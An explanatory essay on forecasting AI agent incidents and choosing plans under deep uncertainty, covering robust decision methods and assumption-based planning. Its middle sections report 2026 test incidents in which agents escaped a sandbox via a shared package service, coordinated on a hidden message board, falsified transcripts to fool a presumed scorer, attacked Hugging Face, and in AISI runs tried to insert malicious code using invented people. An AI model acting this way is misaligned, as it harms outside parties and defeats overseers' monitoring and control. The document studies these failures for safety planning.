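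In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent's affordances, the resources and opportunities for action available to it, from its permissions, the actions people have authorised. For example, an agent that can open a social media site but is not permitted to publish there can still read posts.

An agent's good record with one tool is little help in estimating how often it will fail with another. If the operator lets the agent issue refunds for the first time, there is no refund record, however many bookings the agent has made. The operator has to estimate the failure rate for refunds from scratch.

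A tool can also change without any decision by the operator. Suppose the company behind the booking software adds a button that moves all of a day's appointments at once. The agent may press wrong buttons as rarely as before, but one mistake can now affect 40 customers. The operator should list everything a tool can do, including uses it wasn't installed for, and have somebody try to misuse a test copy. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating such reviews at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

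### When people or the agent react to being watched

A forecast can change the result it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices, influence what people pay, and then use those prices in later predictions. If the operator tells a site manager to expect five incidents, the manager may check every booking and have only one, so the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

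To measure this effect, the operator can give forecasts to the managers of 100 randomly chosen sites and withhold them from the managers of the other 100. Each group would normally have about 100 incidents a month, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 28 between the groups. A smaller effect would take several months to detect.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, or alter the records that people use to monitor it. The operator should compare the agent's log with records the agent can't change, such as bank statements. If the log shows 20 wrong payments and the bank statements show 35, the estimate needs correcting, whether the agent hid the other 15 or failed to notice them.

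### When agents affect one another

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. Most pairs will never interact, but one agent can affect another wherever it writes something the other reads, such as a shared file of customer notes. The operator should list these places and run growing numbers of agents together on test copies of them. If incidents per agent rise with the number of agents, the single-agent rate no longer applies.

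Small tests can easily miss such effects. Suppose one agent in 10,000 starts a harmful practice that others copy. A test with 100 agents has a 99 percent chance of including no such agent, but a deployment of 20,000 has an 86 percent chance of including at least one.

### The Hugging Face incident

All four kinds of change contributed to an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. During the test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

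OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company expected each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents could install software through a shared package service but weren't supposed to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report says these controls balanced security against usefulness, given how the company understood the threat at the time. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it sound.

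The agents used the package service to exchange messages and then reach the internet. The independent investigators came from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents, more than half, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 percent joined the message board. The counts are approximate because some messages were missing and the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

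Many of the inputs were exercises that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents also reacted to observation. They wrongly assumed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

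The agents worked together and reached results that none could have reached alone. Some risked spoiling their own exercises by running experiments to get information for the others. Some refused to join in. Testing the agents one at a time would have shown how persistent they were, but not what they would do as a group.

OpenAI had several warnings:

- **8 May:** An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the package service.
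- **12 May:** An agent left the first message there for other agents.
- **Late May:** Agents reached the internet, and an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **4 July:** The agents' activity made the service crash. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the next day.

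OpenAI could have foreseen that agents would communicate and leave the sandbox, because they had already done both. Even the target had a precedent, since in May agents had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site. The size of the attack was much harder to foresee. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it had surprised her.

OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. The leaders of the July response didn't know how important the message board was, although colleagues had seen the board in May. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, so an estimate from early in that run would have been too low by the end.

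### What 10 runs out of 122 show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

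Ten out of 122 is about 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4.5 to 14 percent. But this average covers seven models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |
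| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5 to 14% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the same behaviour would have produced about 26 such runs instead of ten. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. The intervals assume independence, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

The settings affected the rate too. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. According to OpenAI, the instructions also named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. An operator that applied the 8 percent to its million monthly tasks would expect about 82,000 attacks or other unsanctioned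 actions, which would be far too high an estimate for an agent that books haircuts.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A reduction of that size would lower 8 percent to less than 1 in 1,200, but nobody has shown that it would apply to AISI's test.

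Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that in one test GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI found that, in a simulation, Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An operator choosing between Sol and Astra would need to test both on its own work.

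AISI's result shows that this kind of behaviour can happen and that AISI was relying on an outdated risk estimate. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had reason to revisit it by 21 July, when it published a post about models it had caught cheating in its hacking tests and OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's runs began on 25 July.

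### What complexity theory adds

Kolt and colleagues compare AI systems and their surroundings to other complex systems, such as financial markets, in which many parts interact and small changes can have large effects. They warn of feedback loops, sudden changes in ability that resemble water freezing, and cascades, such as when a power cut disables the internet, which causes more power cuts.

The comparison is not much use for forecasting, because water freezes at a known temperature and nobody knows the equivalent point for an AI model. Kolt and colleagues themselves say that the exact scope and nature of new abilities are unpredictable. To use these ideas, a planner has to turn them into something measurable.

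Some apparent tipping points come from steady progress on many small steps. Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step is 70 percent, it completes the task about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 97 percent, 74 percent. The ability seems to appear suddenly if the operator tests only whole tasks, but testing each step can reveal the progress earlier. This can warn the operator of a harmful ability, such as getting round a spending limit, but not if the agent finds a route that nobody has broken into steps.

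Cascades are easier to measure. Epidemiologists use the average number of new infections that each infected person causes, and the operator can do the same with incidents. If it traces 40 of its 200 monthly incidents to an earlier incident, such as a wrong record that misled another agent, each incident causes an average of r = 0.2 more. The other 160 are original incidents, and the total is

160 / (1 − r).

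| New incidents caused by each incident (r) | Total incidents a month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 320 |
| 0.8 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 1,600 |
| 1 or more | No limit until something stops the spread |

A small increase in r matters much more when r is near 1 than when it is near zero. If the operator gives all of its agents a shared file of customer notes, it should check whether r has risen, even if the monthly total still looks normal. It can lower r by correcting wrong records before other agents read them. A value measured at 200 sites may not hold at 2,000, because each mistake could then reach more agents.

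Kolt and colleagues draw a lesson about timing from pandemics, where border closures work best early, when governments know least, and may achieve little once the evidence is good. The same is true of measures to contain a spreading fault, so waiting for a better estimate can make them less effective. They also note that AI systems with few connections to other systems probably pose less severe risks, and an operator can control those connections.

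### Keeping the agent within tested conditions

An operator that can't extend its estimate to new conditions can keep the agent in the conditions the estimate covers. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's deployment context (its task and surroundings), its affordances (such as its tools) and its permissions. They chose these because people can already restrict a model's tools, whereas experts disagree about which abilities make a model dangerous and at what level. They are concerned with disasters that cause losses above about $1.4 billion, but the same limits also work against wrong bookings.

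To limit the context, the operator might keep the agent out of clinics, where mistakes can do serious harm and staff may have little time to correct them. For affordances, Stix and colleagues ask whether the task requires each tool. For permissions, they recommend the minimum that the task needs, so an agent at one site shouldn't be able to change another site's calendar. They acknowledge that all these limits make an agent less useful, and that pressure to relax them will grow as agents improve.

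Makers of self-driving cars use a similar idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system is designed to drive in, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A car without a human driver must also detect when it is leaving those conditions and respond safely, such as by pulling over. The operator could likewise limit its agent to typed requests for single appointments and have it pass everything else to a person.

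The staff time needed depends on how many tasks fall outside the limits. If people have to do 20 percent of the operator's tasks, at five minutes each, they will need almost 17,000 hours a month, the work of more than 100 full-time staff. If they take over only the 2 percent of tasks that the assessor in the earlier example flags, the operator needs about ten full-time staff. Assuming they cause no incidents themselves, these staff prevent 100 incidents a month, with about 17 hours of work for each one.

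In a staged release, the operator widens the conditions gradually. It might install a new version at 10 sites for a month, at 50 for the next, and then at all 200. Suppose the present version causes about ten incidents a month at 10 sites. If the operator stops the release when the new version causes 16 or more in the first month, it has an 84 percent chance of stopping a version that causes twice as many incidents as the present one, and about a 5 percent chance of wrongly stopping one that is equally good.

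Caution also delays improvements. If the new version would halve the number of incidents, the two months of partial release allow about 170 incidents that an immediate release would have prevented. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI postponed the release of Astra while it re-examined its safety practices. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company strengthened the protections against harmful hacking before releasing the model on 3 September.

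The first stage of a release is a poor test for rare failures and for interactions between agents. If ten sites together handle 50,000 tasks a month, they have only a 0.5 percent chance each month of seeing a failure that happens once in ten million tasks. Agents at ten scattered sites may also never interact. An operator worried about interactions should start with ten sites that share customers or records.

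The incidents of 2026 show that limits can fail even after people have tested them. OpenAI's sandbox failed because the agents found unknown flaws in the one service that connected it to the outside. AISI's agents stayed inside their sandbox, but it had an open internet connection, so they could largely choose how to behave towards outsiders. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

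A second limit, like a second model, helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. OpenAI has since redesigned its research network so that a single break-in shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. The operator could have its bank enforce a daily payment limit, because a fault in the agent's software wouldn't affect the bank's. The operator should record that it has no estimate for conditions its checks and limits don't cover, instead of reusing the old estimate.

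## Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

An operator that has no estimate for some conditions still has to choose a plan for them. Suppose the supplier offers a much more capable version of the agent. The supplier expects nothing worse than the usual scattered incidents. The site managers fear a defect that affects every site at once, and one engineer fears a kind of failure that nobody has seen. None of them can prove the others wrong, so the operator has no agreed probabilities. It can still work out what losses each plan would lead to if each of these people were right, and that is often enough to choose.

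### Three plans and three futures

The operator is considering three plans. It can train a response team at every site, set up a central pool of staff who can shut the agent down remotely, or delay the launch for a year. The table gives invented first-year costs in millions of dollars, including losses from incidents and from missed business.

| Plan | Scattered failures | A common cause | A new kind of failure |
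|---|---|---|---|
| Local teams | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| Central pool with remote shutdown | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Delayed launch | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Local teams are cheapest if incidents come one at a time, but expensive if every site has an incident at once, because 200 teams then have to find the same fault separately. The delay costs about the same in every future because most of its cost is missed business.

A cautious operator might compare only the worst cost of each plan, which is $30 million for the local teams, $15 million for the pool and $10 million for the delay. This rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, picks the delay. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, warns that the rule can lead to very expensive overprotection. Here the delay would cost $5 million more than the pool in the scattered future and $5 million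 less in the worst one.

Another rule compares plans by their regret. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it performs than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Scattered failures | A common cause | A new kind of failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local teams | 0 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Central pool | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Delayed launch | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is the pool.

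### How precise a probability has to be

The two rules disagree, but a rough probability can settle the matter. Let p be the probability of scattered failures, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

- local teams: 25 − 22p
- central pool: 11.5 − 7.5p
- delayed launch: 9.5 − 0.5p

If the other two futures are equally likely, the pool has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 0.29 and 0.93. If they aren't, the pool still has the lowest expected cost for any p between 0.5 and 0.92. A supplier who puts p at 0.9 and a site manager who puts it at 0.6 should therefore both choose the pool if they are comparing plans on expected cost.

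The philosopher John Broome thinks that people who lack good probabilities should settle on a best guess and act on it. The main worry about this advice, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss in *Tough enough?*, is that the best plan for one guess may be terrible for other probabilities that the evidence allows. An operator whose best guess for p is 0.95 would choose local teams because at that figure they cost about $0.3 million less than the pool, but if the right figure is 0.6, they cost $4.8 million more.

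Too much caution about probabilities also has a drawback. Suppose the evidence allows any p from 0.2 to 0.9, and the operator judges each plan by its highest expected cost in that range. That cost is $10 million for the pool and $9.4 million for the delay, so the operator chooses the delay, even though the pool has a lower expected cost over almost nine-tenths of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad object that rules like this give the most extreme assumptions too much influence.

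### When an extra option changes the winner

Minimax regret has a well-known flaw. Suppose another plan is to replace the agent with people at all 200 sites, which would cost $40 million in the first two futures. In the third, the new kind of failure also stops competitors' agents, and the extra business reduces the net cost to $5 million. Someone minimizing expected cost would choose this plan only if they were at least 86 percent sure of a new kind of failure.

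The proposal still changes the regrets because it reduces the lowest possible cost in the third future from $10 million to $5 million. The pool's largest regret rises from $5 million to $10 million, while the delay's stays at $6 million. The delay is now the choice under minimax regret, although neither plan has changed.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler in an election, a candidate who can't win but changes the result. They find the same problem in a rule that picks the plan that is cheapest under the most possible probabilities. With the other two futures equally likely, the pool is cheapest for about 65 percent of the values of p between 0 and 1, the delay for 29 percent and local teams for 7 percent. But if the operator lists three slightly different versions of the pool, each cheapest for a third of the pool's share, then each version gets about 22 percent and the rule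 picks the delay.

One proposed method borrows from approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. The operator would set a fixed limit on cost and choose the plan that stays within it across the widest range of futures. This is a form of robust satisficing, where "satisficing" means settling for a good enough result. Adding a plan to the list can't make a previously losing plan win, because the limit doesn't depend on which plans are listed.

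RAND's researchers usually define a good enough result by its regret instead. Their 2003 study, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defends this by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think that avoiding spoilers matters more. They also point out that an unavoidable catastrophe is still a catastrophe. If every plan would bankrupt the operator in some future at the same cost, every plan has zero regret there, and the measure hides the bankruptcy, which is the most important fact about that future.

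If the operator uses a fixed limit, the choice of plan depends heavily on what that limit is. With a limit of $8 million, the pool is acceptable in two of the three futures and the delay in none. With a limit of $12 million, the pool is acceptable in the same number of futures, but the delay is acceptable in all three. The operator therefore needs a solid reason for its limit, such as the amount of cash it can lose before it has to close.

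### Running a plan through many futures

Three futures are too few for a serious decision. "A common cause" could mean a fault that hits 20 sites for an hour or 200 sites for a week. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which RAND developed around the year 2000, uses computers to test plans against far more futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says that the purpose of the computing is to reach better decisions, without trying to make better predictions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

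1. The people involved in the decision set out their goals, their options and the things they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each based on a different set of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails.
4. The participants revise the plan, or weigh the cost of removing a weakness against the benefit, and repeat the cycle until they settle on a plan.

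In the first step, the operator lists the uncertainties, options, relationships and measures. The uncertainties might include how many incidents occur each month, how many sites a common cause affects and how long a remote shutdown takes. The options are the three plans. The relationships are the equations or simulations used to calculate a result from a plan and a set of assumptions, such as the earlier formula for incidents that cause further incidents. The measures are the results that people care about, such as total cost and the number of customers harmed.

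In one future, the new version might cause 300 incidents a month, a common cause might strike 150 sites, and a shutdown might take four hours. The computer calculates what each plan would cost under those assumptions, then repeats the calculation for the next future. It can't try every combination, because ten uncertain quantities with ten possible values each would give ten billion futures. Analysts therefore choose a sample that covers the ranges. If the operator assumes that a common cause can never strike more than 100 sites, the sample won't include a future in which it strikes 150, however many runs the computer does.

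Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example, in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for new technology and a combination of the two. They used 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent a much larger number of possible ones. They then mapped which policy was preferable for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from standard economic assumptions. The combination was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. Like the range of p in which the pool is cheapest, this result lets people who disagree about a probability see whether their disagreement affects which option is preferable.

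### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

The search in the third step is called scenario discovery. Suppose the central pool goes over budget in 180 of 1,000 futures. Analysts want a short description that fits most of these failures and few of the successes. To find one, they often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with all 1,000 futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice, such as the futures with the fastest shutdowns. Each time, it chooses the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures.

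After many cuts, 200 futures might be left, all with a common cause that strikes more than 120 sites and a shutdown that takes more than two hours. If the pool fails in 150 of these, the description covers 83 percent of all failures, and 75 percent of the futures that fit it are failures. Further cuts might leave 100 futures, 95 of them failures. This narrower description is more reliable, but it misses almost half of the failures. The analysts have to decide whether they need coverage or reliability more, and an operator that wants to prevent most failures would use the broader description.

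The description suggests making the shutdown faster. If it doesn't include the number of scattered incidents, the supplier and the site managers can probably stop arguing about that number, at least for this decision. The 75 percent depends on which futures the analysts chose to run, so it isn't the probability that the pool will fail under those conditions.

Helgeson warns that a division of futures based on one plan may be less suitable for judging another. The division at two hours and 120 sites is based on the pool's weaknesses and gives no information about the delay, so analysts have to repeat the search for each serious alternative.

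### A water plan and an insurance law

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, but the plan did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out the plan.

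The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Of six uncertain quantities, three explained the failures, and only in combination:

- rainfall fell by 10 percent or more;
- the share of rain that reached the underground reserves fell by 3 percent or more;
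- climate change affected imported water more than expected.

The analysts then compared revised plans. Under the adaptive ones, the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and take further action if it grew too large.

| Plan | High-cost cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original plan | about 120 |
| Original plan with five-yearly checks | about 30 |
| Five-yearly checks, more recycling and more storage for dry years | 25 |

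Most of the improvement came from the checks, which required no extra construction at the start. The agency chose the last plan in the table. It could have removed almost all the weakness by making every proposed improvement immediately, but that would have been the hardest plan to carry out. The analysts ranked the plans by difficulty because they had no better data on costs.

This is good evidence that the method can find a specific weakness in a real plan. According to RAND, the method also helped the agency win support from customers who doubted climate change. The results are much weaker evidence that the new plan will save money, because all 200 cases came from a model. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the same problem for RDM in general, because nobody has yet been able to observe the long-run results of the policies it supports.

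The method can also show that a disagreement comes from a single assumption. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. Congress passed a law requiring the government to cover part of the insurers' losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the law, and members wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money.

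RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two quantities that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that the law would save money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the law. It only had to judge whether a future Congress would really leave the victims of a huge attack without help, not predict what that Congress would do.

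### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

The drop from 120 failures to 25 depends on which cases the analysts ran. Both counts would have been different if they had run more cases with dry weather, so the drop may not reflect a large reduction in risk. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this as an objection to robust satisficing, which prefers a plan that is acceptable in more futures. Defining "more" requires giving each future a weight, and those weights look very much like the probabilities that planners were assumed not to have.

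The operator's table shows how this can affect a decision. Suppose the operator accepts any plan with a regret of at most $1 million. The pool is acceptable for scattered failures and for a common cause, while the delay is acceptable for a common cause and for a new kind of failure, so they tie at two futures each. An analyst can break the tie by dividing the futures differently, even if all the costs stay the same. If the analyst splits scattered failures into those at busy sites and those at quiet sites, the pool wins by three to two. If the analyst instead splits new kinds of failure into two groups, the delay wins by three to two.

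The operator could count probability distributions instead of futures, and prefer the plan that has an acceptable expected cost for the widest range of values of p. But if the weights on those values are themselves probabilities, the operator can average the values into a single probability. Somebody who thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 should use 0.4, and doesn't need a special rule for deep uncertainty.

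Mogensen and Thorstad offer a way to interpret the weights given to different probabilities without treating the weights as probabilities themselves. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, even a perfect reasoner would have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. On that view, no value in the range is the true one, so a value's weight can't be the probability that it is true. The weights are more like votes on a committee. If six of ten members support a plan, that measures its support, not the probability that the plan is right.

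Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this reply is. Writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The reply also doesn't help when analysts count futures directly, as they usually do in RDM, because exactly one of those futures will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to escape in that case.

RDM's developers can reply that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs and leaves people to choose the plan. In the water study, the three conditions that caused high costs would have been useful to know even if the count had been 60 or 160. This reply is weaker when somebody presents the counts as a reason to choose one plan over another.

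If a revised plan fails only in futures where the original also fails, it can't have a higher chance of failure, whatever the probabilities are. The operator should check for this before comparing how many futures each plan fails in. If each plan fails in some futures where the other succeeds, the operator can give extra weight to different groups of futures and see whether the preferred plan changes. If it does, the operator needs to make a judgement about probability, and it is better to make that judgement openly.

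### How wrong an estimate can be

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, avoids counting futures. It starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate can be before a plan gives an unacceptable result. In terms of costs, the robustness of a plan q is

α̂(q, c) = max { α ≥ 0 : cost(q, u) ≤ c for every u in U(α, ũ) }.

Here ũ is the best estimate of an uncertain quantity, u is a possible true value of that quantity, and c is the highest acceptable cost. U(α, ũ) is the set of all values within a distance α of ũ, which grows with α. The plan's robustness is the largest α for which its cost is at most c for every value in the set.

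Suppose the operator estimates 200 incidents a month and measures α as a fraction of that estimate. With α = 0.5, the actual number could be anywhere from 100 to 300. A small response team costs $20,000 a month plus $100 for each incident. A large team with better tools costs $50,000 a month plus $20 for each incident.

| Highest acceptable cost a month | Small team stays within it up to | Large team stays within it up to |
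|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | 350 incidents (α = 0.75) | 250 incidents (α = 0.25) |
| $60,000 | 400 incidents (α = 1) | 500 incidents (α = 1.5) |

The small team is more robust if the operator can spend $55,000, and the large team is more robust if the operator can spend $60,000. The calculation doesn't require anyone to say how likely 350 or 500 incidents are. The theory also has a measure called opportuneness, which is how wrong the estimate would have to be for a plan to do much better than expected.

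The first of Sniedovich's two objections is that info-gap theory is not new, because its robustness calculation is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule. To prove this, he treats α as something the planner chooses together with the plan. The reward is α if the plan meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. Choosing the plan and α with the best worst-case reward then gives exactly the info-gap answer.

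The second objection, which matters more in practice, is that the calculation covers only values near the estimate, and under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be poor. If the operator learns that 4,000 incidents are possible, the figures in the table stay the same. With a limit of $55,000, the small team still ranks higher under info-gap theory, although it would cost $420,000 in such a month and the large team would cost $130,000. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* repeats both objections and equates the robustness measure with an older one, the radius of stability.

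Sniedovich also shows how much the answer can depend on the estimate. In his example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, under info-gap theory the investor puts 60 percent into the first asset. If both are 20, the share is 50 percent, and the robustness almost doubles. Other estimates can move the share anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

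Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis isn't local, because the sets usually expand without limit and nobody assumes that the estimate is right. He accepts that a different estimate will usually change the decision, and that the worst-case rule can always describe an info-gap choice after the fact if we suppose that the planner believed in a suitable limit on the uncertainty. But real planners can't adjust their beliefs to make a plan look acceptable, and they may not know any limit.

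Even when planners know a limit, the two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose the operator is sure there will never be more than 600 incidents. At 600 incidents, the large team would cost $62,000 and the small one $80,000, so the operator would choose the large team under the worst-case rule. If the operator can't afford more than $55,000, both teams would be over budget at 600 incidents. Under info-gap theory, the operator would choose the small team because it stays within budget over a wider range of incident numbers.

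Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are addressing different points on the first objection. Sniedovich is right about the mathematical form, and Ben-Haim is right that the theory gives different advice from the usual worst-case rule with a fixed limit. Ben-Haim's reply to the second objection is weaker because, although the sets can expand without limit, the calculation stops at the first unacceptable result, so nothing beyond that point affects the ranking.

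Ben-Haim's better defence is that, under certain conditions, a more robust plan is also more likely to succeed. In the example, with a limit of $55,000, the small team is affordable whenever the large one is, and also when there are between 250 and 350 incidents, so it is at least as likely to stay within the limit, whatever the probabilities. But when several quantities are uncertain, such as the number of incidents and the time each one takes, each plan may cope with conditions that the other can't, and the more robust plan may then be less likely to succeed.

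The operator can use info-gap theory when the only concern is staying within a firm limit. If the size of an overrun matters too, as it does between $130,000 and $420,000, the operator must also compare how the plans perform far from the estimate.

### Use on AI so far

People have mostly proposed these methods for AI and rarely applied them. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles for AI governance researchers, introduces the methods and discusses how to use simulations of social and technical systems to find robust policies. The general technique, exploratory modelling, runs a model under many different assumptions to see what could happen. One suggestion is that policy organisations test their plans against thousands of combinations of events, such as a blockade that stops chip exports from Taiwan and the various ways governments might respond. No published AI study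 appears to report measured results like those of the Californian water plan.

Planning for AI is harder than planning for water in at least one respect. The water agency's analysts could build on established knowledge of how rain reaches underground reserves, but nobody has an equally well-tested model of how a new agent will behave or how governments will react to it. If several organisations rely on the same model, an error in it can also spoil all of their plans at once. However, an operator can replay thousands of tasks on a test copy of its agent and use the results to set the ranges in its model, whereas a water agency can't replay a drought.

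No list of futures is complete. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the idea that plans that do well in all the futures people have thought of are also more likely to avoid disaster in the others, but they aren't sure they accept it. The operator can again work from effects instead of causes by testing its plans against many combinations of how many sites a failure reaches, how long it goes unnoticed and how much it costs per hour.

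Such a test can reveal a hidden assumption in the operator's table. The pool costs only $15 million in the third future because the remote shutdown works. If a new kind of failure also disabled the shutdown, the pool might cost $30 million, as much as the local teams. Its largest regret would rise from $5 million to $20 million, and the delay would then have the smallest maximum regret. The pool would have the lowest expected cost only for p between about 0.66 and 0.86. Before the supplier and the site managers argue further about p, the operator should find out whether it can shut down an agent that has stopped following instructions.

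## Deciding in advance what will change the plan

Suppose the operator tests the remote shutdown, finds that it works and chooses the central pool. That choice depended on conditions that may not last. In the Californian water plan, most of the improvement came from checks every five years that would prompt further action. The operator can build in its own checks by deciding what to watch, what value will prompt action and what the action will be. It should decide these while nothing is wrong, because once incidents start to rise, somebody will usually have a reason to delay.

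### Finding the assumptions that carry a plan

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The method takes an existing plan and looks for what its authors took for granted. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions about the future and pick out the important ones, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
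2. Find the important assumptions that could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts for them. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows a change in how likely an assumption is to fail.
4. Define shaping actions, which usually help an assumption to hold.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, uses the example of a dinner date that depends on an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour in advance for the loan of another car is a hedging action. The operator's list might begin like this:

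| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents stay near 200 a month | Daily count | Repair the most common failures | Arrange for temporary staff |
| The remote shutdown works | Weekly test at five sites | Keep its controls outside the agent's software | Show site staff how to cut off the agent's access |
| The supplier announces updates | Version number each morning | Put a notice period in the contract | Keep a copy of the previous version |

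The operator might easily leave out the last assumption, because the supplier has always announced its updates. Dewar thinks the method helps most with hidden assumptions like this, and suggests showing the list to people who didn't write the plan. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully done so.

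A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues imagine an army that assumes the United States will remain the world's main peacekeeper. If the United Nations steps into one conflict, the assumption hasn't necessarily failed, so planners have to judge how many such cases would show that it has. Technical signposts are often clearer. For example, when another country demonstrates a weapon, planners know roughly how long the weapon will take to reach the troops.

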